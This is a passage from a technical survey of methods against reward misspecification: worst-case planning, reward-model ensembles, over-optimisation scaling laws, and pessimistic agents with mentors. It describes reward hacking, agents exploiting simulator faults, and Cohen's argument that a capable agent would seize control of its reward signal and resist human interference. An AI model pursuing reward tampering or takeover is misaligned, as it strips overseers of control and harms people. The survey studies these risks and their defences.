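The linear program needs an explicit list of states. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) removes that requirement by training a policy step by step toward the same objective, so states and actions can be continuous. The other bottleneck was obtaining a posterior. *Mavrl* (2026) trains a network to approximate one from several types of human feedback together, and Bajgar and colleagues do so from demonstrations.

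Bajgar and colleagues also measured the benefits and drawbacks of caution in 100 random grid worlds, with five short demonstrations in each. They compared policies that maximise average return with policies that maximise CVaR over the worst tenth of the posterior, using three ways of estimating the posterior: ValueWalk, which is slow but accurate; their own faster method; and AVRIL, an older fast method. True return is scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 100. The worst-tenth scores for all three methods use ValueWalk's posterior.

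| Posterior from | True return, averaging | True return, cautious | Worst tenth, averaging | Worst tenth, cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk | 75.4 | 75.8 | 59.9 | 62.1 |
| Bajgar and colleagues | 70.8 | 66.9 | 49.0 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL | −22.2 | 36.7 | −86.3 | 14.0 |

Caution made little difference to true return with the two better posteriors, but with AVRIL's it turned a policy worse than random into a mediocre one. AVRIL was badly overconfident. Its 90% intervals contained the true reward in only 52% of states. It is encouraging that caution helped most where the agent's probabilities were least reliable, although it fell far short of making up for a bad posterior. The rewards in these worlds were also normally distributed, as the methods assumed, so the test provides little evidence about a goal missing from the list.

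CVaR can also be used for caution about something other than goals. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026) applies it to three planners for situations the agent can only partly observe, with guaranteed limits on estimation error. One setting moves the planners from ordinary averaging to increasing caution. They guard against unlucky outcomes under a given reward function. For language models, *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that concentrates on the responses a learned reward model scores worst. This doesn't protect against responses the reward model overrates, because they aren't among the worst-scoring ones. Closer to the original idea, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) plans for the worst reward function among those that correlate with the proxy.

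### What caution costs

A robot that avoids lava because it is unfamiliar will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that the robot will need to ask the designer further questions. In the grid worlds, a cautious agent would have rejected even the policy that was best under the true reward. That policy had a worst-tenth score of −4.1, compared with 62.1 for the cautious policy, because it did nothing to avoid states the demonstrations had left uncertain.

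Filan asked why an agent should not simply maximise expected value. Hadfield-Menell replied that a robot whose prior treats good and bad surprises as equally likely may drive straight through the lava, because the lava might turn out to be good for it. He defended caution as a substitute for the belief that unforeseen things are more likely to be catastrophic than wonderful, which is hard to write down. Filan pointed out that this belief needs a prior with a long tail on the bad side only, because symmetric tails would cancel. An agent with such a prior could simply maximise expected value. Caution is therefore most defensible where designers are confident that surprises are mostly bad but can't say how bad or how often. Of two cases from Brown and colleagues, an unknown object on a motorway fits this description much better than an unknown pattern on a carpet. They note that even on the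 motorway, a car that considers only the worst cases may never merge into busy traffic.

The more goals the agent considers plausible, the more likely the max-min rule is to reject a useful plan. When plans are scored relative to doing nothing, the rule prefers a plan to doing nothing only if the plan scores higher under every candidate goal. If a useful plan independently has a 99% chance of scoring higher under each goal, it will pass this test 37% of the time with 100 goals and less than 0.01% of the time with 1,000.

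A short list of candidate goals may leave out the true one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) gives a bound on how long the list must be. If one of the hypotheses generates the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ its posterior never falls below δ times its prior. An agent can therefore keep every hypothesis at or above that level and judge a plan by the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. But if the true hypothesis has a prior of one in a million and the designer wants to be 99% sure of keeping it, the agent must keep every hypothesis with a posterior of at least one in 100 million. There could be up to 100 million of these, and any one of them could block a plan. When the hypotheses are about people's goals, the guarantee also requires a correct model of how people act on those goals.

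If a robot does nothing useful, its designers will be tempted to drop the strangest candidate goals or to exempt safe-looking plans from the worst-case test. The search will then favour plans that exploit any mistake they make in doing so.

The tidying robot's sealed boxes (X) score −120 under one of its two goals, so a robot that judges each plan by its lowest score under any listed goal washes the cups (Y) instead. It will still replace the desk with drawers (Z) if it can, because the goal that protects the desk isn't on the list.

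## Penalising disagreement among learned reward models

A worst-case planner needs a list of candidate goals, but a learned reward model is a single neural network, trained on people's comparisons, that gives each outcome one score. Designers can get a list by training an ensemble of such networks for the same job. They then lower a plan's score when the networks disagree about it, hoping that disagreement identifies the plans where the proxy reward is wrong.

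### How true reward rises and falls

By 2022 researchers had often seen over-optimisation in language models but had rarely measured it, because measuring it takes many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose score they defined as the true reward. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The team trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of these labels, optimised language models from the GPT-3 series against the proxies, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

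They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the model and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, while reinforcement learning changes the model itself. If d is the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one, the gain in gold reward follows these curves:

best-of-n: gain = d (a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d (a − b log d)

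Here a sets how fast gold reward rises at first, and b sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. Each method has its own values of a and b. If a were 1 and b were 0.2, best-of-n sampling would reach its highest gain, 1.25, at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. The gain would fall back to zero at d = 5, which takes about 200 billion samples. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000.

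Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters did not over-optimise more than one with 1.2 billion. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was nearly the same. The argument that a stronger planner needs a better goal model could still hold, because making a policy larger is different from making it search harder.

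Normally distributed errors that are independent of true reward can't make gold reward fall, so at least some of the proxies' errors must have been non-normal or dependent on true reward.

Direct alignment methods, which train a policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model, have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements used in place of gold reward.

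In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias reported a larger measurement in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, using a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy could reach with up to 8,192 samples. This peak grew roughly as the square root of log M. For the smallest proxy, that curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for growth in proportion to log M and 57.1% for growth in proportion to M. The evidence that growth is slow is therefore stronger than the evidence for its exact form.

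Their explanation treats the gold rewards of different responses as independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M responses and carries no information about any others, so the best an agent can do is pick the highest of 2M draws. A policy that diverges from the original by K nats also can't gain more than σ√(2K). Together these limits give

average gain ≤ σ √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

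where p is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. With p = 1, the limit from the data is 3.8σ for 600 comparisons and 5.2σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises the ceiling by only 37%. Optimising beyond about log(pM) nats gains nothing the data can support and risks over-optimisation. To double that distance, a designer would have to square the number of comparisons, roughly speaking. More feedback of the same kind is therefore a slow remedy, which makes it attractive to find out where a reward model is unreliable and avoid those places.

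### Three rules for an ensemble

Thomas Coste and three co-authors proposed three ways to combine an ensemble's scores, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, summarise:

- the mean of the members' scores, μ
- the lowest score that any member gives
- μ − λσ², where σ² is the variance of the members' scores and λ sets the strength of the penalty

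Coste's team used ensembles of three to ten members and found that taking the minimum score and penalising variance both reduced reward hacking. Jacob Eisenstein and co-authors reached similar conclusions for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, but wrote in their paper's title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". They found that the members of an ensemble can fail in the same way, and that the minimum could do worse than the mean when an ensemble was too small or its members were too alike.

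Adding members to an ensemble does not reduce the errors they share. Suppose each member's score is the true reward plus two independent errors, one shared by all members and one its own, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single member is then typically off by 1.41, the mean of ten members by 1.05 and the mean of a thousand by 1.00, because averaging reduces only the separate errors. Disagreement also reflects only the separate errors, so if all the members overrate a plan by the same 5 points, they disagree about it no more than about a plan they judge correctly.

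A search that penalises disagreement will therefore steer away from plans that only a few models overrate and toward plans that all of them overrate. The tidying robot could have this problem even with a hundred reward models. If all of them were trained on evenings when nobody touched the desk, their data doesn't cover what happens when somebody does.

### One formula behind the rules

Coste's three rules look like separate inventions, but Hahami and colleagues derive all of them from one formula. Let p be the agent's distribution over the reward r of a plan. With an ensemble, p gives each member's score equal probability. Now imagine an adversary who can replace p with any other distribution Q, at a cost of β for each nat of KL divergence from p. (This β has nothing to do with the β of noisy rationality.) The agent scores the plan at the lowest total the adversary can reach:

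effective reward = min over Q of [ E_Q(r) + β KL(Q‖p) ]

To solve this, let Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and let Q* be the distribution p(r) exp(−r/β) / Z, which is p tilted toward low rewards. The definition of KL divergence then gives, for every Q,

E_Q(r) + β KL(Q‖p) = β KL(Q‖Q*) − β log Z

KL divergence is zero when two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, so the adversary's best choice is Q*. This leaves

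effective reward = −β log E_p[exp(−r/β)]

If β is very large, the adversary can't afford to change p, and the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, changing p costs nothing, so the adversary puts all the probability on the lowest score and the effective reward becomes the minimum. For values in between, the formula expands into a series:

effective reward = μ − σ²/(2β) + κ₃/(6β²) − …

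κ₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative if a few scores lie far below the rest. For a normal distribution, κ₃ and all later terms are zero, so the variance penalty is exact, with λ = 1/(2β).

Suppose the tidying robot has ten reward models and is considering replacing the desk with drawers. Eight of the models give this plan 10 points. The other two reflect the owner's habit of leaving the desk alone and give it 0. The mean is 8 and the variance is 16.

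| β | Effective reward | Variance penalty, μ − σ²/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 10 | 7.05 | 7.20 |
| 5 | 5.88 | 6.40 |
| 2 | 3.17 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.61 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | −8.00 |

Suppose the robot could wash the cups instead, which all ten models score at 6. With β = 5, the full formula scores the drawers at 5.88, so the robot washes the cups. The variance penalty scores them at 6.40, so the robot gets rid of the desk. The penalty isn't cautious enough in this case because it ignores how lopsided the models' scores are. With β = 0.5, the variance penalty is too cautious, since it scores the drawers at −8 although no model rates them below 0. If the two dissenting models had learned the same thing as the other eight, all the rules would score the drawers at 10 for any β.

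Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β equal to the strength of the KL penalty that training already uses, which would remove the need to tune λ. They acknowledge that the two numbers serve different purposes and needn't match. For small ensembles they recommend the variance penalty over the full formula, because a handful of scores gives little information about the finer shape of a distribution. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical error of 71% for five members. As with worst-case planning, the members' scores also need a common zero point.

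The same paper derives a formula with the opposite sign, β log E_p[exp(r/β)], by treating the choice of a response as Bayesian inference. Under this formula uncertainty raises a plan's score, and with β = 5 the drawers would score 9.05. The probabilities alone don't determine which sign the agent should use. The pessimism comes from the imagined adversary, which the designer has to add.

### A penalty for unfamiliar answers

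An agent can also estimate uncertainty without an ensemble. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train one extra network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical responses. The network predicts badly on responses unlike its training examples, so Yu and colleagues subtract a multiple of its squared error from the reward model's score. Earlier researchers added this kind of error to the reward to make agents explore.

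They tested the penalty on best-of-n sampling with a 3-billion-parameter language model and up to 512 samples per question. They trained the predictor only on responses to GSM8K, which consists of school-level maths word problems. MATH-500 contains harder maths problems, and BigBench-Hard covers a different domain. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best number of samples and then at 512.

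| Questions | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the over-optimisation on GSM8K. On BigBench-Hard, choosing the most familiar response and ignoring the reward model worked twice as well as combining familiarity with the reward model's scores. Using those scores had become harmful there, and the penalty only partly offset their effect.

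It is less clear that the penalty measures uncertainty about reward. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first among 1,000 responses, even though it also ignored the required answer format. The penalty moved it to 996th place. On another question, the penalty raised a short, correct solution in the right format from 976th place to first. Yu and colleagues think the missing format raised the penalty because it was unfamiliar. If so, the penalty works by favouring ordinary responses, which is close to having the agent imitate a trusted policy. That helps when ordinary responses are usually right, but the penalty will miss exploits that look ordinary and may rule out unusually good plans.

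Accuracy also depends on the predictor's design. When the predictor learned to predict a random network's outputs instead of the reward model's activations, accuracy at 512 samples never exceeded 74.9% on GSM8K. A more elaborate predictor with half the prediction error of a simple one ended slightly lower, at 80.2% compared with 82.2%, so training a better predictor doesn't necessarily improve the warning signal. Yu and colleagues suggest that the elaborate predictor had also become good at predicting unfamiliar responses, so its errors no longer stood out.

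### Whether disagreement tracks error

All these penalties depend on a link between uncertainty and error, which Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states as an explicit assumption. For any action in any state,

average size of the reward error ≤ f(σ_m, σ_h)

where σ_m is the disagreement among the agent's own value estimates, σ_h is the disagreement among human annotators, and f increases with both. The method divides an action's estimated value by a number that grows with the two kinds of disagreement. With the settings Singha used, this is

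score = estimated value / (1 + σ_m + σ_h)

The assumption is hard to satisfy in a useful way. If f is zero when all the models agree, the assumption implies that unanimous scores are never wrong, which the desk example contradicts. If f is large when all the models agree, the inequality may hold, but it doesn't separate the unanimous scores that deserve trust from those that don't. The assumption is most plausible when errors come from too little data or ambiguous instructions, and least plausible when they come from something all the models leave out.

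Division also moves every score toward zero, which raises negative scores. An action with an estimated value of −10 and a total disagreement of 1 gets a score of −5, which beats a well-understood action worth −6. Singha proves that more disagreement lowers the score only for actions with a positive estimated value. Subtracting a penalty doesn't have this problem.

Singha tested the method on grid worlds where the agent earns 10 points for reaching a goal, loses 0.1 for each step, and earns 4 points in certain trap cells that the true reward doesn't include. On the smallest grid, an ordinary learning agent learned to visit the trap about 16 times per episode, while the cautious agent almost never did. On the largest grid, the method cut visits by 93.6% compared with a standard deep-learning agent. When Singha removed the annotators' disagreement from the formula, the agent on the smallest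 grid still visited the trap about four times. Its own value estimates had converged on the trap's false reward as it gained experience there.

The simulation builds in the assumption, so these results don't support it. One of the three simulated annotators has a standard deviation of 1.0 at the traps and 0.2 everywhere else, so disagreement reveals exactly where the reward is false. With real annotators, the worst cases would be traps that mislead all of them equally.

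Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. The cautious agent's true return on the smallest grid is −4.0, the return for walking all 40 steps without reaching the goal. Yet its observed return is 9.1, which suggests that it did reach the goal. The paper gives the gap between these two returns as 3.2, but it should be 13.1. For the largest grid, the paper reports both 10 and 274 trap visits by the same method over the last 100 episodes.

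The tests on simulated robots are no more conclusive. On a two-legged walker, standard methods reached returns of about 350, while the cautious method stayed near 110. Singha treats a return of 110 as a sign of proper walking because a separate policy, trained with a penalty on jerky movement, scored about the same. But a robot that had learned less would also have a low return.

### Caution before further training

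Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that a policy trained more cautiously at first is more likely to hack its reward later. They trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter language model, on AI-labelled comparisons between responses. They did this at three levels of conservatism, where a higher level holds the policy closer to its starting point. They then trained each version further on GSM8K questions, using the average score of three small reward models as the proxy reward and the share of correct answers as the true reward.

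The damage measure adds up how much more the proxy has grown than the true reward, each relative to its starting value. It came to 31.1 at the lowest level of conservatism, 43.0 at the middle level and 145.8 at the highest. Disagreement among the reward models also rose with conservatism, although the more conservative policies gave responses that looked more like the reward models' training data.

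Three settings are too few to support a general claim. Sahoo and colleagues report a perfect rank correlation, but this is weak evidence because three unrelated numbers fall into increasing order one time in six. They also report no repeat runs that would show how much the damage varies by chance. A higher level of conservatism also strengthened the penalty during the later training, so the difference may not come from the first stage at all.

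The measure of damage is also fragile. At the lowest level, the gap between proxy and true reward was about −3 million. Scores of ordinary size can produce such a gap only if one of the starting values was almost zero. The measure ignores negative gaps, so this run counted as the least damaged even though it was the most erratic.

The mechanism that Sahoo and colleagues propose also conflicts with their results. They argue that conservatism makes a policy's responses less varied, which gives later training less room to improve it without reward hacking. But their appendix proves that variety should stay the same or increase with conservatism, and in the experiment it hardly changed. Conservative early training may still sometimes make later hacking worse, particularly if the two stages use different proxies, but testing this would take more settings and several runs of each.

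### Rejecting updates that look harmful

An agent that keeps learning can lose a good goal model by training on faulty rewards. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, designed an agent that checks new experience before learning from it. The agent has a reward model and an estimate of long-run value. When an observed reward differs enough from the reward model's prediction, the agent does the following:

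1. It copies itself twice and trains both copies for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
2. It predicts how each copy would behave and scores that behaviour with its current reward model and value estimate, which stay fixed during the comparison.
3. It keeps the new experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other.

In one test, an agent should push a box upward, but a faulty cell gives 5 points for behaviour that moves the box down. The copy that has learned about the 5 points starts to pursue them. The current reward model, trained before the agent encountered the faulty cell, assigns less value to this than to pushing the box up, so the agent discards the experience.

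If the agent's estimate of a policy's return is always within ε of the true return, then a copy trained on experience the agent accepts is at most 2ε worse than the copy without it. The agent also never rejects experience that would improve the true return by more than 2ε. Both guarantees apply to a single comparison and don't limit the combined effect of many accepted updates.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. It did about as well as an agent trained on the true reward in all seven tasks, while the ordinary learning agents hacked their rewards. But a much simpler method, training the reward model on the initial data and never updating it, also matched the true-reward agent in five of the seven. The check mattered where the initial reward model contained errors. Without it, an agent in one grid world learned to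 take a forbidden shortcut, and in one run a simulated robot's predicted return rose far above anything it could achieve while its true performance collapsed.

The method needs initial experience that contains no hacking. Without it, the agent did no better than an ordinary one, though in the box task 300 training steps in a safe version of the environment were enough. The check also has to begin before the agent learns to value the exploit. A variant that compared the agent before and after a single training step failed to stop the exploit, because by the time one step changed the agent's behaviour, its value estimate and reward model already favoured the exploit. If the initial reward model already favours an exploit, the check has no basis for rejecting it. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of a boat-racing agent that circles to collect bonuses instead of finishing the course.

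In all seven tests the agent's existing estimate was better than the faulty rewards it later received. When the existing estimate is the faulty one, the same rule preserves the error, because the agent can't tell a corrupted reward from a correction. Suppose the tidying robot values replacing the desk at 50 points, replaces it, and gets a rating of −1,000 from the owner. The rating is so far from the robot's prediction that the check begins. The copy that learns from the rating leaves desks alone, so the current reward model scores that copy lower and the robot discards the rating. The guarantee doesn't help, because ε is now more than 1,000 points.

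## Uncertainty about how the world works

A robot with a perfect goal model will still choose a bad plan if its world model wrongly predicts a good result. Suppose the tidying robot has ten cups to put away. Carrying them one at a time is worth 7 points to the owner. Carrying all ten in one stack is quicker, so it is worth 10 points if they arrive, but −50 if they fall. The robot has only ever carried two or three cups at once, and its world model predicts that the stack will arrive 98% of the time. The predicted score is 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 50 = 8.8, so the robot builds the stack. If the true chance is 30%, the plan's expected score is −32.

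### Plans that exploit a faulty prediction

The optimizer's curse applies to predicted results as much as to rewards, so a search favours plans whose results the world model overrates. Underrating a plan's results does much less harm. If the stack were perfectly safe but the robot predicted that it would fall, the robot would make ten trips and the owner would lose 3 points.

Errors about the world are easier to correct than errors about the goal. The robot's world model improves when it sees the cups break, whereas seeing the post go under the sofa gives it no evidence that hiding post is bad. But the robot corrects its world model only after the damage is done. If it wrongly expects a plan to go badly, it may never correct that error, because it avoids trying the plan.

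Small errors also build up over a long plan. If each predicted step has an independent 1% chance of being badly wrong, a 50-step plan has a 39% chance of containing at least one such step.

*RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier cases in which agents scored well in a simulation by exploiting its errors, with behaviour that would earn little in the real world. In one, a hide-and-seek game that OpenAI ran in 2019, agents exploited faults in the simulated physics, for example by forcing ramps through the walls and out of the playing area.

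Agents without a separate world model may have the same weakness. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends an earlier theorem about agents that perform almost optimally across a wide range of goals. Anyone who can query such an agent can approximately reconstruct its environment from the answers, even if the agent acts partly at random and sees only part of its surroundings. This suggests that an agent with no explicit world model still has knowledge that could be wrong, though the theorem doesn't show that such agents exploit the errors.

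### Subtracting a penalty for uncertain predictions

The problem is most serious in offline learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't test its plans before using them. Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, set the standard remedy. MOPO lowers the predicted reward of each step according to how uncertain the world model is about it:

penalised reward = predicted reward − λ × uncertainty

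Suppose the penalties are large enough that, for every policy, the total penalty is at least the gap between its predicted return and its true return. Call the policy with the highest penalised return "chosen", and let π be any other policy. Then

true(chosen) ≥ predicted(chosen) − penalty(chosen)

≥ predicted(π) − penalty(π)

≥ true(π) − 2 × penalty(π)

The first and last steps rely on the assumption about the size of the penalties, and the middle step holds because the agent chose the policy with the highest penalised return. The agent therefore does nearly as well as the best policy whose results it can predict reliably, but it may do much worse than an excellent policy unlike anything in the record.

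MOReL uses a cut-off instead of a graded penalty. If the world models in an ensemble disagree too much about a step, the agent treats that step as leading to a permanent halt with a very low reward.

Both methods estimate the world model's error from an ensemble, so, as with reward models, they can miss errors that all the members share.

More recent systems still restrict planning. The wrench-fitting robot of Boyalakuntla and colleagues (2026) subtracts a penalty for disagreement about long-run value. Dreamer 4, a 2025 agent, learned to obtain diamonds in the game Minecraft entirely from recorded play, by practising inside a learned world model. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, so a learned model can support very long sequences of actions without the agent's performance collapsing. But training also kept Dreamer 4 close to the recorded players' behaviour, so its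 success is little evidence of what an unrestricted search would do with the same model.

### Two readings of a reward signal

When an agent learns its goal from a reward signal, its world model must also predict the reward. If the agent is wrong about where reward comes from, it is therefore wrong about both the world and its goal.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that such an agent can't tell a message about its goal from the thing the message refers to. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains this with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number, and a computer passes it to the agent as its reward. Two world models explain the agent's past rewards equally well:

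- **The distal model:** the reward is the number on the box.
- **The proximal model:** the reward is the number the camera sees.

An agent could test the proximal and distal models by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, which would rule out the distal model. The best plan under the proximal model is to control what the camera sees and make sure nobody can ever interfere.

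Showing the agent such a trick in training and pressing a button to mark the reward as false doesn't help much, because the proximal model then becomes "the number the camera sees, unless somebody presses the button", which fits the new data too. Cohen thinks that making the proximal model more and more complicated in this way might eventually stop an agent from considering it, and would like people to investigate this.

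The argument that a very capable agent would seize control of its reward has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it tests a hypothesis when the information is worth the cost.
3. It doesn't start out considering the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Testing the two models is cheap.
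5. An agent with a rich enough choice of actions could probably gain lasting control of its reward.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one at a game, if winning is possible.

The last assumption matters because people would resist. However secure its reward is, the agent can make it slightly more secure by using more resources, for instance to defend against comets, and people need some of those resources to grow food.

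How far ahead the agent plans affects the second and fourth assumptions. Suppose the tidying robot receives a daily rating from 0 to 1 through the owner's phone. Honest work earns 0.8, and the robot gives the proximal model a probability of 1%. If that model is right, controlling the phone would earn 1 every day. A test that forfeits a day's rating if the distal model is right loses 0.99 × 0.8 ≈ 0.79 on average. Learning which model is right gains an average of 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 for each later day, so the test is worthwhile only if the robot plans about 400 days ahead. If the robot finds a test that loses only 0.01, planning five days ahead is enough. Cohen expects clever agents to find tests that sacrifice little reward, and considers agents that plan only a few steps ahead much safer.

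Cohen also accepts that the third assumption fails for a chess program. "Reward comes from winning" is a far simpler hypothesis than one involving the Earth, a computer and a recorded result. The assumption is more plausible for a robot that already needs to understand phones and cameras to do its job.

### Whether agents pursue reward at all

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) challenges the idea that trained agents want reward. Rewarding an agent for picking up rubbish strengthens the parts of the agent that recognise rubbish, seek it out and put it away. On this view, reward shapes the agent during training but needn't become its goal, so the agent may not care about the reward signal.

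Cohen replies with the example of an agent that must play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To succeed, it must use the score to work out what counts as success in each game, then try to raise the score. The agent behaves the same whether or not we call this wanting reward. In a related reply, reported in the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

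Whether an agent pursues its reward signal depends on its design. A planning agent does so by construction if it predicts its future reward signal and picks the plan with the highest prediction. Turner's objection is stronger for policies without an explicit search, because training can produce good behaviour without making the policy pursue reward. Cohen's example of video games shows that some tasks require the agent to learn its goal from a score, but it does not show that an agent trained on such tasks would treat every score the same way.

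A designer can also change what the planner predicts. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies when agents have a reason to tamper with their rewards and which designs remove it. In one design, the agent scores imagined futures with its current reward function instead of the reward it would receive at the time, so it gains nothing by changing the function. If that function scores camera images, the agent could still gain by covering the camera, so the function has to score the agent's beliefs about the world instead. Somebody must supply such a function, and an agent that learns one from a signal faces the two readings again.

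### An agent that plans for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that breaks the second assumption, because it avoids risky tests even when the information would be valuable on average. It applies worst-case planning to world models instead of to a list of reward functions. Each world model predicts both observations and rewards, and the predictions may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent also has a mentor, such as a person or a trusted policy, who can choose an action when the agent asks. At each step the agent does the following:

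1. It ranks its world models by posterior probability.
2. It keeps models from the top of the list until their total probability exceeds a fraction β. (This β is separate from the one in noisy rationality.)
3. It finds the lowest value of each policy under any of the models it kept, then picks the policy whose lowest value is highest.
4. It decides whether to follow that policy or hand over to the mentor.

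In symbols, with M_β for the models it kept and V for expected discounted return on a scale from 0 to 1, the policy is

argmax over policies of min over models in M_β of V(policy, model)

The robot with ten cups might have these four world models:

| World model | Probability | Value of one tall stack | Value of ten trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tall stacks are steady | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Tall stacks wobble | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
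| Tall stacks usually fall | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| The floor is slippery | 0.05 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Averaging gives the stack 0.75 and the ten trips about 0.58. With β = 0.8, the agent keeps the first two models. The stack's worst value is 0.8, so the agent still builds it. With β = 0.9, the agent also keeps the third model. The worst values become 0.1 for the stack and 0.5 for the trips, so the agent makes ten trips.

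To decide whether to hand over, the agent draws one world model at random from its posterior, and one model of how the mentor behaves. It calculates X, the value of letting that mentor act in that world. Y is the value of its own best policy in the worst case, and Z is a random positive number, for example one drawn evenly between 0 and 2. The mentor acts if

X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0

When β = 0.9, Y is 0.5. If the agent then draws a mentor who uses a tray, in a world where using one is worth 0.8, there is a 15% chance that Z is small enough for the agent to ask. The agent therefore asks more often when the mentor might do much better. It also always asks when every policy might be worthless.

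### What the agent guarantees

Cohen and Hutter prove three results:

- In the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's.
- The probability of asking the mentor falls to zero.
- For any event in a suitable class, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to make it happen for the first time.

The first two results depend on what the agent learns by asking. As long as the mentor might do much better, the agent keeps handing control to the mentor and observing what happens. The world models that stay near the top of its list eventually predict the results of acting this way correctly. If the mentor's way of acting is better, the worst-case value the agent calculates for it rises until the agent adopts it.

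A pessimistic agent can also outperform its mentor, so pessimism isn't the same as imitation. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between heads, which earns 1, and tails, which earns 0.5, so it averages 0.75. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time, which earns a higher average.

The third result follows from the variety of world models on the list. Let E be any event, such as somebody removing the desk that belonged to the owner's late father, and let μ be the true world model. The list also contains a model μ_E that matches μ until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, the two models make the same predictions, so no evidence can change the ratio of their probabilities, c_E.

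The posterior of the true model is unlikely ever to fall far below its prior, so the posterior of μ_E is also unlikely to fall very low. If β is close enough to 1, the agent can't reach a total of β without including μ_E. The worst-case value of any policy that would cause E immediately is then zero. Either some other policy has a positive worst-case value and the agent prefers it, or none does and the mentor acts. The probability that this protection lasts for the agent's whole lifetime is at least

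1 − (1 − β) / (c_E × prior probability of μ)

The designer doesn't have to define E or even think of it. The robot that averaged over two goals replaced the desk because the desk wasn't part of either goal. If the owner or mentor has never removed the desk, the pessimistic robot leaves it alone, because its list includes a world where removing the desk ruins everything.

The same argument may apply to seizing the reward signal. Taking over the owner's phone is worth almost 1 under the proximal model, but very little under a model in which reward measures her actual satisfaction. An agent that keeps both models gives the takeover the lower value and has no reason to test which model is right. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument and say that a pessimist should take worrying arguments more seriously than reassuring ones.

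### What the guarantee costs

Protecting against one unprecedented event out of a million possible ones requires extreme pessimism. Suppose the true model has a prior of 1%, and c_E is one in a million, which is about right if describing the event takes 20 bits and the prior halves with each extra bit. For 99% confidence, 1 − β can be at most 0.01 × 0.000001 × 0.01, or one in ten billion. The mentor can relax this limit by acting alone at first, so that the agent starts with strong evidence for the true model. Even if that evidence raised the model's probability almost to 1, the limit would only rise to one in a hundred million.

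At such settings, the agent also avoids harmless novelties. For every new event of similar complexity, whether burning down the flat or folding a towel into thirds, the list contains a world in which that event ends all reward. The agent can't do either until the mentor has done it first. Once the mentor folds a towel this way and rewards continue, the agent rules out the model that predicted otherwise. But if the owner has already thrown away an heirloom, the guarantee no longer protects the next one under the description "throws away an heirloom".

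The guarantee may also not cover complicated events. An event that takes 40 bits to describe has a c_E of about one in a trillion. With the same prior and β, the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing.

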